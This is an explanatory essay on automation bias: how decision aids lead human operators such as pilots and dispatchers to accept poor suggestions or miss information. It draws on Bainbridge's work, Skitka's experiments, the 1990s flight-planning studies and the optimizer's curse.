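# How automated aids lead human operators to accept poor suggestions and overlook critical information

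## Operators, decision aids and the two kinds of error

A decision aid is software that alerts a person to a problem, diagnoses a situation or recommends an action, but leaves the decision to that person. Pilots and flight dispatchers use decision aids to choose routes, plant operators to trace faults, air traffic controllers to spot aircraft on converging paths, and clinicians to prescribe. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call all of these users operators, meaning people who run or supervise a technical process. Aids usually improve operators' average performance, but they also lead operators to make errors they would seldom make unaided. Since about 1980, psychologists and engineers have tried to establish what these errors are and when they occur.

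### What automation left for people to do

Decision aids arrived in workplaces that automatic control had already changed. Once a machine holds an aircraft's altitude or a plant's temperature, nobody has to adjust it from moment to moment. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with "an arbitrary collection of tasks". In practice the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

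Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator can raise a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while a novice's output swings back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like the novice, and will have to take over just when something has broken and the plant needs unusual handling. The operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who must take over within seconds has no time to do so and acts on very little information.

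Monitoring is harder than it looks. Vigilance experiments had shown by 1950 that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Some plants made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

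Bainbridge's last point about monitoring applies most directly to decision aids. If engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and weigh more factors, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, yet the computer is there because human judgement was not good enough. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". That seems too strong for some work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A dispatcher who could never search ten thousand routes can still see that one runs through a thunderstorm, if the screen shows the weather and the dispatcher looks at it.

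*Ironies of Automation* is mostly argument, with few measurements. Airlines provided some support for its claim about skill. When copilots on wide-body jets with sophisticated autopilots were promoted to captain on older, simpler aircraft, instructors noticed that their manual flying had slipped. Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, quoted a training manager whose airline had doubled the en-route training time for such pilots. They also reported that no accident investigation had yet cited lost flying skill as a contributing factor.

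Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge also found it odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions don't cover a situation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies this criticism to human factors itself, arguing that training, procedures and automation all treat human variability as a liability, though few of them would work without it.

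### What an aid can do

An aid can gather data, alert the operator, diagnose the situation or recommend a response. Some systems also carry out the response. Researchers call the machine's share of this work the degree of automation.

Systems for dealing with ice on aircraft show how the functions differ. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) describes a survey in which 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who responded relied mainly on sight to detect ice, although pilots cannot always see every surface, such as the tail. The researchers designed a system that would estimate how badly ice was affecting the aircraft from the way it behaved. A strip of light across the instrument panel would catch the pilot's attention, one display would show where the ice was, and another would recommend what to do about it. In severe icing, the flight controls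 would automatically keep the aircraft away from dangerous angles.

A status display shows where the ice is and leaves the pilot to decide how to respond, whereas a command display shows the pilot what to do. In a car, a map with traffic jams marked in red is a status display, and an instruction to turn left is a command. A command helps when time is short because the operator doesn't have to work out what to do about the diagnosis, but it also removes a chance to notice that the diagnosis is wrong.

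The icing group tested both forms on 27 commercial pilots in a moving simulator. Nine had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had neither. Each pilot flew 20 approaches, and the aids were right 70% of the time. In one comparison, Bragg and colleagues report a stall rate of 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. According to *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, which reports the same experiment, inaccurate information did the most damage when it came as a command or when the pilots did not know the icing condition.

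### Commission, omission and the words around them

An operator makes a commission error by following an aid's wrong advice, and an omission error by missing a problem that the aid did not report. For example, a driver commits the first error by following a car navigation system's directions past a sign and into a closed road, and the second by missing an exit because the system gave no instruction. The road signs were correct in both cases, and a driver with a paper map would probably have read them.

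*Automation*, a report to NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, counts as commission errors both following an aid without checking other information and following it when other information contradicts it. By that definition, a commission error need not be foolish. Wiener and Curry describe a DC-9 whose control column began to shake, the signal for an imminent stall, during takeoff from Denver. Airspeed and pitch were normal and the warning was false, but the crew abandoned the takeoff and the plane ran off the end of the runway, injuring some passengers. The pilots had a split second to decide and could have crashed if they ignored a genuine warning, so they "probably had little choice" but to believe it.

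Three further terms describe the behaviour behind such errors. Automation bias is using an aid's output instead of looking for and weighing information oneself, as when the driver stops reading signs. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than one should, and so missing its failures. Over-reliance is a broader term for depending on an aid more than its accuracy in the situation warrants.

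The terms overlap, and accidents are hard to classify under them. In December 1972 the crew of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 near Miami became absorbed in a landing-gear light that would not come on. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and that the aircraft was descending, and they flew it into the ground. Their lapse resembles complacency, but the three men were busy with the light. It is not a clear omission error either, because an altitude chime did sound. Some researchers doubt that complacency is a sound concept at all, since calling an operator complacent assumes a standard for how often the operator should check.

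The vocabulary developed piecemeal. Wiener and Curry, of the University of Miami and NASA, wrote in 1980 that the question was no longer whether engineers could automate a cockpit function but whether they should. They linked heavy automation to boredom, complacency and eroding competence, and too little automation to fatigue and high workload. They also worried that "smart" alarms, with logic too complicated for pilots to check, would lead to over-reliance. The term "automation bias" came from joint work in the 1990s by Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, a psychologist at NASA's Ames Research Center. In a 1996 book chapter, they asked whether human decision makers and automated aids were made for each other.

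A year later Parasuraman and Riley proposed four terms to describe how people deal with automation. Use is the operator's voluntary switching on or off of automation. Misuse is over-reliance, which results in monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse, which Bainbridge had also complained about, occurs when designers and managers automate functions without regard for the effect on people, so that the operator's role becomes a by-product of the machine.

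Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give examples of both misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills refused to use automatic controllers and lost the benefit. Any remedy for misuse risks increasing disuse, which is easy to forget when the accident reports are all about misuse.

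The terms became less precise as they moved into discussions of artificial intelligence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, which merges it with over-reliance. That may do no harm in policy work, but an experimenter needs to know whether a person looked at the contrary evidence and discounted it or never looked, because the two failures may need different remedies.

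### Better on average

Aids can still be worth using despite these errors. The ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft is flying toward terrain, became mandatory in the United States in 1974. Wiener and Curry report that crashes into terrain then fell dramatically worldwide, even though pilots complained about the system's many false alarms.

One of Skitka's experiments shows both the gain and the new errors. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint, they had to press the right button. Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six more. Skitka told the students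 that the aid could fail and that the gauges and other instruments never did.

| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |
| Correct responses, the 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | (none given) |

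The aid led to about eleven more correct responses when it worked and about six fewer when it failed, a net gain of about five. If operators behaved the same way with an aid that failed more often, or failed on events more important than a laboratory gauge, the result could be a net loss.

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. When Skitka asked them afterwards how often the aid had been right, they estimated about 82%, below the true figure of 94%, so simply overestimating the aid does not explain what they did. The students were working for course credit, and professionals with lives at stake may behave differently, but the icing experiment with commercial pilots suggests that experience does not fully protect operators.

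### Too many options and too much to read

Engineers build aids because technical work overloads people with options and information. Smith, McCoy and Orasanu (2001) observe in *Distributed Cooperative Problem Solving in the Air Traffic Management System* that individual operators could not cope if they had to consider fully all the relevant goals and data.

A task's solution space is the set of all options open to the operator, and it multiplies with each added choice. A flight with a choice of three directions at each of ten points has 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049, possible routes. Adding a choice of four altitudes on each leg raises the total to about 62 billion. People consider only the few options that come to mind, and even these can be hard to compare because they differ in many respects. In an example from Wiener and Curry, a captain who has to divert must compare airports by present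 and forecast weather, runway length, type of approach, surrounding terrain, maintenance, fuel cost and passenger facilities. Software can search thousands of options and rank them, but only by the criteria and data that its designers supplied. It may fail badly in a situation they did not anticipate, a weakness known as brittleness. The operator then gets a poor suggestion without having seen the alternatives.

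The data space is all the information an operator could look at while deciding. Around 1980, a Boeing 747 had 455 separate warnings and cautions and a DC-10 had 418. Pilots tend to do unfamiliar tasks one at a time, and Wiener and Curry note that a pilot working on a difficult turn may stop watching airspeed altogether. Aids therefore filter the information, sound alarms, or draw attention to certain items on a display by marking them, which researchers call cueing. But these aids can lead an operator to overlook an item the software left unmarked, or to lose one among everything else on the display. One fault can also set off an alarm flood, which is more alarms in a short time than anyone can read and act on.

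Flight planning involves a vast number of possible plans and a large amount of data. The 30 airline pilots in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning* had to deal with both in a single task.

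## The flight-planning experiments of the 1990s

In a study published in 1994, Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy examined how people's planning changes when a computer proposes a plan. They asked pilots to find a new route for an airliner that had just taken off and had storms ahead of it, and gave different pilots different amounts of computer help. Pilots who had to draw their own routes often missed the most efficient one, but several who were shown a computer's suggestion accepted a route between two severe storms.

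Flight crews rarely fly their original plan exactly, because storms move, airports close and traffic backs up. Their airline's dispatchers and air traffic controllers help them settle on a new plan, which has to balance safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort. Some of the rules are flexible, as Smith, McCoy and colleagues point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment. Over the continental United States, for instance, 33,000 feet is an eastbound altitude, but controllers may let a westbound aircraft use it when nobody is coming the other way. The report lists the uncertainty of the weather forecast, as well as what it predicts, among the things a full description of the planning problem must contain, but the researchers' own program used only the prediction.

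### The Flight Planning Testbed

Before they built the Flight Planning Testbed program, the researchers studied five airline crews in a flight simulator. *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, by Smith, Layton and McCoy, explains that they wanted to find out whether an aid should recommend complete flight plans and whether it should answer the pilot's own "what if" questions.

In the 1994 experiment, the pilot worked at two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route and any weather the pilot selected, such as fronts, clouds, radar or winds. The pilot could view the current weather or the forecast for an hour later. The other screen listed each leg of the route with its altitude and turbulence, and compared up to four plans by arrival time, flying time, remaining fuel and distance. Turbulence appeared by default, but the pilot had to request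 winds.

In the sketching version of the program, the pilot chose the whole route himself by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the program calculated altitudes, times and fuel. The constraints version kept the sketching tool and added a search. The pilot could set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the program would find the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route at the start of each case, found by searching with limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The experimenters told pilots in the automatic group that they could accept this suggestion, keep the original plan or develop their own.

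Thirty male pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, volunteered. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version, trained them for about an hour and a half, and gave them all the same four cases in the same order. The pilots talked aloud as they worked, which left a record of what they considered as well as what they chose.

### Cheyenne to San Antonio

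The third case was the hardest. The pilot was two minutes out of Cheyenne, Wyoming, on a summer flight to San Antonio, Texas, with thunderstorms over a large area ahead. The storm tops were between 28,000 and 43,000 feet. One of the tallest storms was directly on the route, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000 feet. The pilot could go around to the west or the east, but both routes had problems. The weather was realistic because the researchers had based it on data from the National Center for Atmospheric Research.

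When the program searched for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, it returned an eastern route between two large, severe storm cells. The forecast showed a gap between them, but summer thunderstorms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged with the aircraft between them. The route also passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense cell. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it did not favor routes with more room for error. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the same search returned a western route, which the researchers considered much more reasonable. They had chosen this case because the automatic suggestion would be a bad one.

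One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three of ten in the constraints group and four of ten in the automatic group.

At least three of the four pilots in the automatic group who accepted the computer's eastern route had also explored another way around the storms. Nine of the ten pilots in that group worked out specific routes on more than one side, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the constraints group. The comparison may slightly overstate how much the automatic group explored, because its pilots began with an eastern route on the screen and needed to add only a western one to cover both sides.

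The think-aloud record of A9, a pilot in the automatic group, shows how someone could consider an alternative and still accept the suggestion. Before looking at any weather, A9 compared the suggested eastern route with the original plan on time, fuel and turbulence. He then compared the two against the weather and sketched a western alternative, which left the original route at Amarillo and headed for Roswell, New Mexico. The program predicted moderate turbulence up to 29,000 feet over the last third of that flight, so he rejected the western route and took the eastern one. In the debriefing he said that he would prefer the western route.

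C8, a pilot in the constraints group, had much the same information as A9 but chose a different route. He glanced at the weather and asked the program for a route with no turbulence and no precipitation, so he got the eastern suggestion too. He also sketched a western route and found moderate turbulence on a leg late in the flight. He raised the aircraft's altitude on that leg to avoid the turbulence, tried to find out what was causing it, and sketched a second western route for comparison. After a long look at how the weather was moving, he chose his first western route, knowing he might have to change it later. A9 had decided on the basis of the turbulence, although the aircraft could fly 4,000 feet above the top of it.

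The one pilot in the sketching group who chose the poor eastern route, S6, did so without any suggestion. He chose his route one step at a time. From Pueblo, Colorado, he could go to Tucumcari, New Mexico, or Amarillo, Texas, and he picked Amarillo because it was farther from a storm. From Amarillo he picked Wichita Falls, which took him between the same two severe cells. He never compared a whole eastern route with a whole western one. In the debriefing he too said the western route was clearly better.

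S6 also used the wrong weather map. He decided against going west because of storms on the forecast map, but for a decision so early in the flight he needed the current map, which showed no storms south of Pueblo. Several pilots made the same mistake, planning the first part of the route from the forecast and apparently not knowing which map they had open. The screen gave the time of the weather shown, but they evidently didn't take it in. They failed to find information in a crowded display, and S6 did so without having received any suggestion from the computer.

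### What the pilots lost without a suggestion

The case before the San Antonio flight suggests keeping the search tool, although the San Antonio flight alone might have suggested removing it. Eight minutes after leaving Oakland, California, for Joliet, Illinois, the pilot found a solid line of thunderstorms across his path and could go north or south of it. The southern part of the line looked smaller, which made the south tempting, but a southern route had headwinds and a northern one had tailwinds.

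Four of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose southern routes, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern route. Nine of the ten pilots in the constraints group and all ten in the automatic group chose the northern route.

Three pilots in the sketching group never opened the wind display and so did not realise that they would face a headwind. One of them, S6, sketched a single southern route, checked it for turbulence and accepted it. Failing to open the wind display does not explain all four southern choices, however. Eight of the ten pilots in the group had worked out routes on both sides of the storm, so at least two of the four who went south must have considered a northern route in some detail. The program could have shown them the time and fuel for both routes side by side. Some pilots also could not tell from the wind charts how strong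 the wind was or which way it blew.

The constraints group looked at the winds even less. Seven of its ten pilots never opened the display, yet nine of the ten took the better route because the search had proposed it. Much of the value of such a tool comes from making up for information that pilots have not looked at, but this also means that a good result does not prove that the pilot understood the situation.

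On the San Antonio flight, some pilots had great difficulty finding any satisfactory route by hand. Two in the sketching group each made six attempts before settling on one. Another drew and chose a route around the eastern side of the entire storm system, which kept him out of the gap but burned 24% more fuel than the western route. Losses were smaller in the first case, a flight from Portland, Oregon, to Northbrook, near Chicago, where two pilots in the sketching group used more fuel because they left the original route later than they could have.

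The two kinds of loss are hard to compare. In every case except the San Antonio flight, all the plans that pilots chose were acceptable with any version, though the sketching group's independence led to plans that took more fuel and time. The bad suggestion could have put an aircraft in a thunderstorm. Which version is better overall depends on how often the program would suggest such a route in daily use. We can't estimate that from the experiment, because the researchers included the bad suggestion on purpose.

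### Why the pilots accepted the route

Layton, Smith and McCoy considered whether the pilots had relied on or trusted the computer too much, but they called terms like "overreliant" and "overtrusting" "rather shallow labels". A designer can tell from these terms that something went wrong between the pilot and the suggestion, but not what the pilot did or failed to do. And if overreliance means accepting a recommendation blindly, it does not describe pilots who generated an alternative, examined it and gave a reason for rejecting it.

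The researchers instead offered an explanation with several parts, based on what the pilots did and said. The first part was that pilots judged plans by a single criterion. Much like A9, several pilots in the automatic group produced a western route, either by sketching it or by relaxing the search limits, then dropped it when they saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes in the last third of the flight. The psychologist Amos Tversky had described this strategy in 1972 as elimination by aspects, in which a person discards an option as soon as it fails on one feature instead of weighing its good and bad features against those of the other options. The strategy saves effort and often works, but here it led pilots to reject a route because of turbulence without asking whether the remaining route had a worse problem. S6 used a version of it when he chose each point by its distance from the nearest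 storm.

Once these pilots had discarded the western route, they saw no other plausible plan, so they stopped searching and accepted the eastern one by default. It was the first suggestion they had received and was still on the screen. A pilot with the sketching version who rejected his western route would have had only the original plan to fall back on. That plan ran straight into a storm, so he would have had to draw another route.

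To explain why the gap between the storms did not alarm the pilots, the researchers relied mostly on the Portland flight, where a line of thunderstorms again blocked the way and all thirty pilots went around it to the north. The program's route turned back toward the destination as soon as it had cleared the storm. Nine of ten pilots in the constraints group and nine of ten in the automatic group took that route, but only two of ten in the sketching group did. Six others in that group drew a more cautious route that stayed farther north.

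The difference arose because pilots who sketched a route had to choose each leg. At Dupree, South Dakota, a pilot could turn southeast toward Sioux Falls, close to the forecast storm, or continue toward Redwood Falls, Minnesota. To choose, he zoomed in on that part of the map and saw how close the storm would be. He then began to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One pilot said, "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go."

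Pilots with the search tool received the same leg as part of a finished route. Most of them looked at it on the national map, where it appeared to clear the storm, and many did not display the navigation routes they could have used to build another path. C4, a pilot in the constraints group, asked for a route without turbulence or precipitation, checked that the suggested route was short and left plenty of fuel, and selected it. Nothing he said suggests he considered whether the storm might move. He did not have to make a decision at Dupree, so nothing drew his attention there.

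The program's route and the more cautious ones were all reasonable on the Portland flight. The same way of working was risky on the San Antonio flight because the gap itself was the uncertain spot. The researchers found no sign that the pilots in the automatic group who accepted the eastern route had considered how the weather around it might change.

This account fits the records well, but the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. A9's stated reason for rejecting the western route is good evidence that he used one criterion. His silence about the gap is weaker evidence that he never thought about it, because people do not say everything they think. In the debriefings, A9 and S6 both preferred the route they had not taken, which suggests that they could recognise the better route when they compared each route as a whole. They may also have changed their minds because an experimenter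 was now asking about the choice.

The researchers had also not foreseen the result on the Portland flight, and explained it only after seeing it. They had predicted in general terms that pilots with automatic suggestions would think less about uncertain forecasts, but had not realised that this would affect the choice of northern route. They admitted that, as designers, they had overlooked the uncertainty much as their pilots did. For the San Antonio flight, however, they had predicted before the experiment that some pilots in the automatic group would accept the eastern route.

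If overreliance means depending on an aid more than its accuracy in the situation warrants, the four pilots in the automatic group did over-rely on it, however much they explored. The researchers object that calling this overreliance explains nothing, and they seem to be right. If the pilots simply trusted the program too much, a warning that it can be wrong might have helped, but if they never examined the gap, the warning would have helped only by leading them to examine it. Skitka's students knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

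### How much thirty pilots can show

The program's suggestion had less effect in the fourth case, a flight from Albuquerque to New Orleans. An isolated storm near Dallas was drifting slowly northeast. Going north of it saved about three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel, roughly 2%, while going south gave more protection if the storm grew or moved. The program suggested the northern route. Seven pilots in the automatic group took it, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that chance could easily produce. C8 asked for two suggestions, both to the north, but went south after considering the uncertainty of the forecast. A7, in the automatic group, also rejected the suggestion after comparing it with a southern route of his own. A third of the thirty pilots went south, which was a defensible choice. The researchers thought the suggestion may have mattered less because there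 were far fewer plausible routes.

| Pilots, out of ten in each group | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Portland to Northbrook** | | | |
| Took the program's northern route | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Worked out routes on both sides of the storm | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Oakland to Joliet** | | | |
| Took a northern route, the faster way | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Worked out routes on both sides | 8 | 5 | 4 |
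| **Cheyenne to San Antonio** | | | |
| Took the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Worked out routes on both sides | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| **Albuquerque to New Orleans** | | | |
| Took a northern route | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Worked out routes on both sides | 6 | 5 | 9 |

The best-known result is also among the least secure. In the NASA report, Smith and colleagues wrote that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". That compares four pilots out of ten with one out of ten. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small groups, gives a p of about 0.30. This means that if five of these twenty pilots were going to take the eastern route whichever version they had, random assignment would still split them at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05. Combining the two groups that had the search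 tool lowers p only to about 0.21, with seven of those twenty pilots taking the eastern route against one of ten in the sketching group.

The numbers are so small that one pilot's choice can change the result considerably. If S6 had turned toward Tucumcari instead of Amarillo, the count would have been four to none. If one more pilot in the sketching group had made S6's choice, "four times as many" would have become "twice as many".

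The evidence that sketching led pilots to use more fuel on the flight to Joliet is somewhat better. The researchers reported a chi-square test with p below 0.044, but that test is unreliable with so few pilots in a category. An exact test across the three groups gives about 0.09, and comparing the sketching group with the two search groups combined gives about 0.03. The Portland result is far stronger. Two of the ten pilots in the sketching group took the program's route, compared with eighteen of the other twenty. A difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

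The experiment gives strong evidence that a search tool changes which route pilots take, but the strongest evidence comes from a case in which every choice was reasonable. A suggestion could plausibly lead pilots into a bad route through the same mechanism, and the think-aloud records support this, but the counts alone don't establish it.

The results in the table also don't fully support the idea that suggestions make people stop looking. None of the twenty pilots with a search tool worked out a route on the other side of the storm on the Portland flight, but nearly everyone in the automatic group did on the San Antonio flight. The pilots seem to have looked further when the problem was visibly difficult, though four of them still accepted the bad route.

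The design has other limits. All the pilots had the cases in the same order, so those in the automatic group saw two sound suggestions before the bad one, which may have raised their trust in the program. If so, trust affected the result more than the researchers allowed for. Only one case had a bad suggestion, so the result could depend partly on that particular map. The pilots also planned alone, with a program they had learned that day. On a real flight, a dispatcher or controller might have questioned the route.

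Eight of the thirty pilots accepted the poor plan, including four of the ten in the automatic group. Later accounts have overstated this result. For example, a 2010 review of research on automation says that "a majority" accepted the plan.

### Dispatchers, and the joint paper

The researchers had built the program for airline dispatchers, who plan and amend routes from the ground, as well as for pilots. In a second study, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) ran the same experiment with 27 dispatchers. They asked when computer suggestions influence a dispatcher's planning, for better or worse, how the dispatcher's thinking changes, and how well dispatchers recognise that a flight needs a new plan and find one.

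Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, used the experiments with the 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots to examine a common safeguard against brittle programs. Designers know that a program may be brittle, either because they failed to foresee a situation or because they deliberately kept its model of the task simple. They usually leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to notice when the program is wrong. The experiments test this safeguard because every pilot and dispatcher was free to reject the program's suggestion.

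Smith, McCoy and Layton concluded that how well a person can guard against a program's mistakes depends on what the program does before the person decides. A suggestion that arrives while people are still working out the problem can affect how they understand the situation and how they compare possible solutions. When they check the program's work, they may already see the problem as the program presented it. If the suggestion is bad, it can strongly influence them toward a bad decision.

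The pilots' results do not fully support the emphasis on an early suggestion. In the constraints group, where pilots saw a suggestion only if they asked for one, three of ten chose the eastern route. In the automatic group, where the suggestion appeared without a request, four did. This small difference gives little reason to think that an unrequested suggestion is much worse. Timing could still matter, though, because a pilot could ask for a suggestion very early, as C8 did after only a brief look at the weather.

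Adding the dispatchers brings the number of people per version to about nineteen. If one in ten people using the sketching version and four in ten using the automatic version took the eastern route, as among the pilots, that would be about two people against eight, and Fisher's exact test would give a p of about 0.06. So even a repeat that closely matched the pilot study would leave some doubt about the size of the effect. It would show that the problem is not limited to people trained as pilots. But because the dispatchers did the same experiment, their choices could not show whether people would accept a different bad suggestion as readily as a route through a gap between two storms.

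## How a search through many options arrives at a poor suggestion

The program that suggested a route between two Texas storms found the shortest route within its limits, as its designers had intended. Any program that searches for the best option can make a poor suggestion in this way, because it can compare options only on the factors its designers included. For statistical reasons, the more options such a program compares, the more it also tends to overstate how good its best one is.

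### Model, constraints and score

A search program uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if the operator chose each option. For a flight, the model might combine a map, a wind forecast and the aircraft's fuel consumption. Constraints rule out some options, such as routes with turbulence, and a score ranks the rest, perhaps by distance or fuel. The program returns the option with the best score. Good search methods skip most of the options without changing the result, because they can prove that none of those would have the best score.

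Smith and colleagues point out that the engineers who build such programs cannot fully model a complex system. Congestion in American air traffic is an example of a factor they can miss. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began letting airlines file the routes they preferred, since airlines knew their own costs best. But the airlines' dispatchers had little information about congestion, which FAA traffic managers had previously handled. One dispatcher complained that controllers kept flights from Washington to Cincinnati at 23,000 to 27,000 feet when the airline had planned for 35,000 or 39,000. The northern route into Dallas-Fort Worth saved fuel for a single flight, but around noon eight to ten extra flights from Southern California would often take it, and traffic managers would send five of them back to a longer southern route.

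A program can also treat a soft rule as a hard one. The flight computers on modern airliners can list nearby airports for a diversion. According to *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid* (Watts, Christmann and colleagues, 2012), the list includes only airports where the aircraft could land normally. A pilot with a severe emergency might accept a runway that is too short for the usual safety margins, but it would not be on the list. The program's strict limits similarly excluded the better western route to San Antonio.

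Treating a forecast as fact is more dangerous when the program also looks for the shortest route. A route five miles from a forecast storm and a route fifty miles from it both count as clear, and the closer one is usually shorter. The program therefore tends to choose routes that leave little margin if the storm moves. Suppose one route takes 100 minutes but has a 20% chance of needing a 60-minute detour, and another takes 108 minutes with no such risk. The first route takes 112 minutes on average, but a program that ignores the chance of a detour will rank it higher.

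In 1994, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning* concluded that there was no feasible way to reason adequately about such uncertainty, or to trade off safety, cost and comfort. Designers can now use probabilistic forecasts, but these help only if the program's score accounts for the probabilities.

The score may also leave out a goal. NASA's Emergency Landing Planner recommends runways to the crew of an aircraft in trouble, ranking them by the risk of flying there, approaching and landing. It does not consider hospitals or repair facilities. If a passenger is having a heart attack, the runway it ranks first may be the safest to land on but too far from a hospital.

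Such omissions make a program brittle. They do no harm when the missing factor doesn't affect the ranking, so the program can do well in testing and routine use. When the factor does matter, the program presents a poor suggestion in the same way as it presented the good ones.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if a program leaves out nothing important and its estimates are right on average, its estimate for the option it returns will be too favourable on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it comes from choosing the option with the best estimate. An option can look best because it is good or because the error in its estimate is favourable, and in a large comparison both are usually true of the winner.

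*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer*, a 2019 essay on their article, contains a short proof. In the essay the options have values to maximise, but the same argument works for routes with costs to minimise. Call the route that the program chooses K and the route that is truly cheapest M. The program chose K, so K's estimated cost is no higher than M's. M is truly cheapest, so K's true cost is no lower than M's. Subtracting estimated from true cost gives:

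true cost of K − estimated cost of K ≥ true cost of M − estimated cost of M

The right-hand side averages zero, because M is the same route whatever the estimates are, and the estimates are right on average. The left-hand side therefore averages zero or more, so the chosen route tends to cost more than the program estimated. The average is zero only if the program is certain to pick the best route.

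The effect grows with the number of options. Suppose every route truly costs 100 units and the errors in the estimates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 2. The lowest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the best-looking of ten routes appears to cost about 96.9. For 100 routes the figure is 2.51 standard deviations, and for 1,000 it is 3.24. The best-looking of 1,000 routes would therefore appear to save a dispatcher about 6.5%, even though all the routes cost the same.

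Real routes differ in cost, so searching more of them does help. The last two columns of the table assume that true costs also vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 2.

| Routes compared | Estimate for the best-looking route, if all truly cost 100 | Estimate for the best-looking route, if true costs vary | True cost of that route, if true costs vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96.9 | 95.6 | 97.8 |
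| 100 | 95.0 | 92.9 | 96.5 |
| 1,000 | 93.5 | 90.8 | 95.4 |

As the search grows, the cost of the chosen route falls, but the gap between its estimated and true cost grows from about 2.2 to 4.6.

These figures assume that the errors are independent and normal. The proof holds without either assumption, but the size of the gap depends on both. Routes on the same map share many legs and the same wind forecast, so their errors tend to rise and fall together. An error common to every route doesn't affect which one ranks first. If three-quarters of the variance in the errors were common to all the routes, the best of 1,000 in the first example would look like 96.8 instead of 93.5.

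The effect also shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the original article gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. If the spacing equals one standard deviation of the errors, the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time and overestimates the chosen option by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With a spacing of three standard deviations, those figures become 98% and 0.07. Because of a simulation mistake, the original article put the first overestimate at only 0.22, which made the effect appear to shrink faster than it does.

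### When some estimates are worse than others

In all these examples, the route with the lowest estimate is still the best choice, although it is not as good as it looks. A different route can be the best choice when the program estimates some options less accurately than others.

Suppose 100 routes each have a true cost of 100. Ninety run through settled weather, and their cost estimates have a standard deviation of 2. The other ten pass near storms, and theirs have a standard deviation of 6. A search for the lowest estimate will return one of those ten about 89% of the time. Even if those ten truly cost 103, making them the worst routes, the search will still return one of them about 62% of the time. The search favors them because larger estimation errors make very low estimates more likely.

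Smith and Winkler propose using Bayesian statistics to adjust each estimate before comparing them. The program moves every estimate toward the typical cost of such routes, and moves the less reliable estimates further. When true costs and errors are both normally distributed, each estimate keeps a fraction of its difference from the typical cost. That fraction is the variance of the true costs divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. For example, routes might typically cost 100, with true costs that have a standard deviation of 2. An estimate of 95 whose error has the same standard deviation keeps half its difference from 100 and becomes 97.5. An estimate of 92 whose error has a standard deviation of 6 keeps a tenth of its difference and becomes 99.2, so the first route now has the lower estimate.

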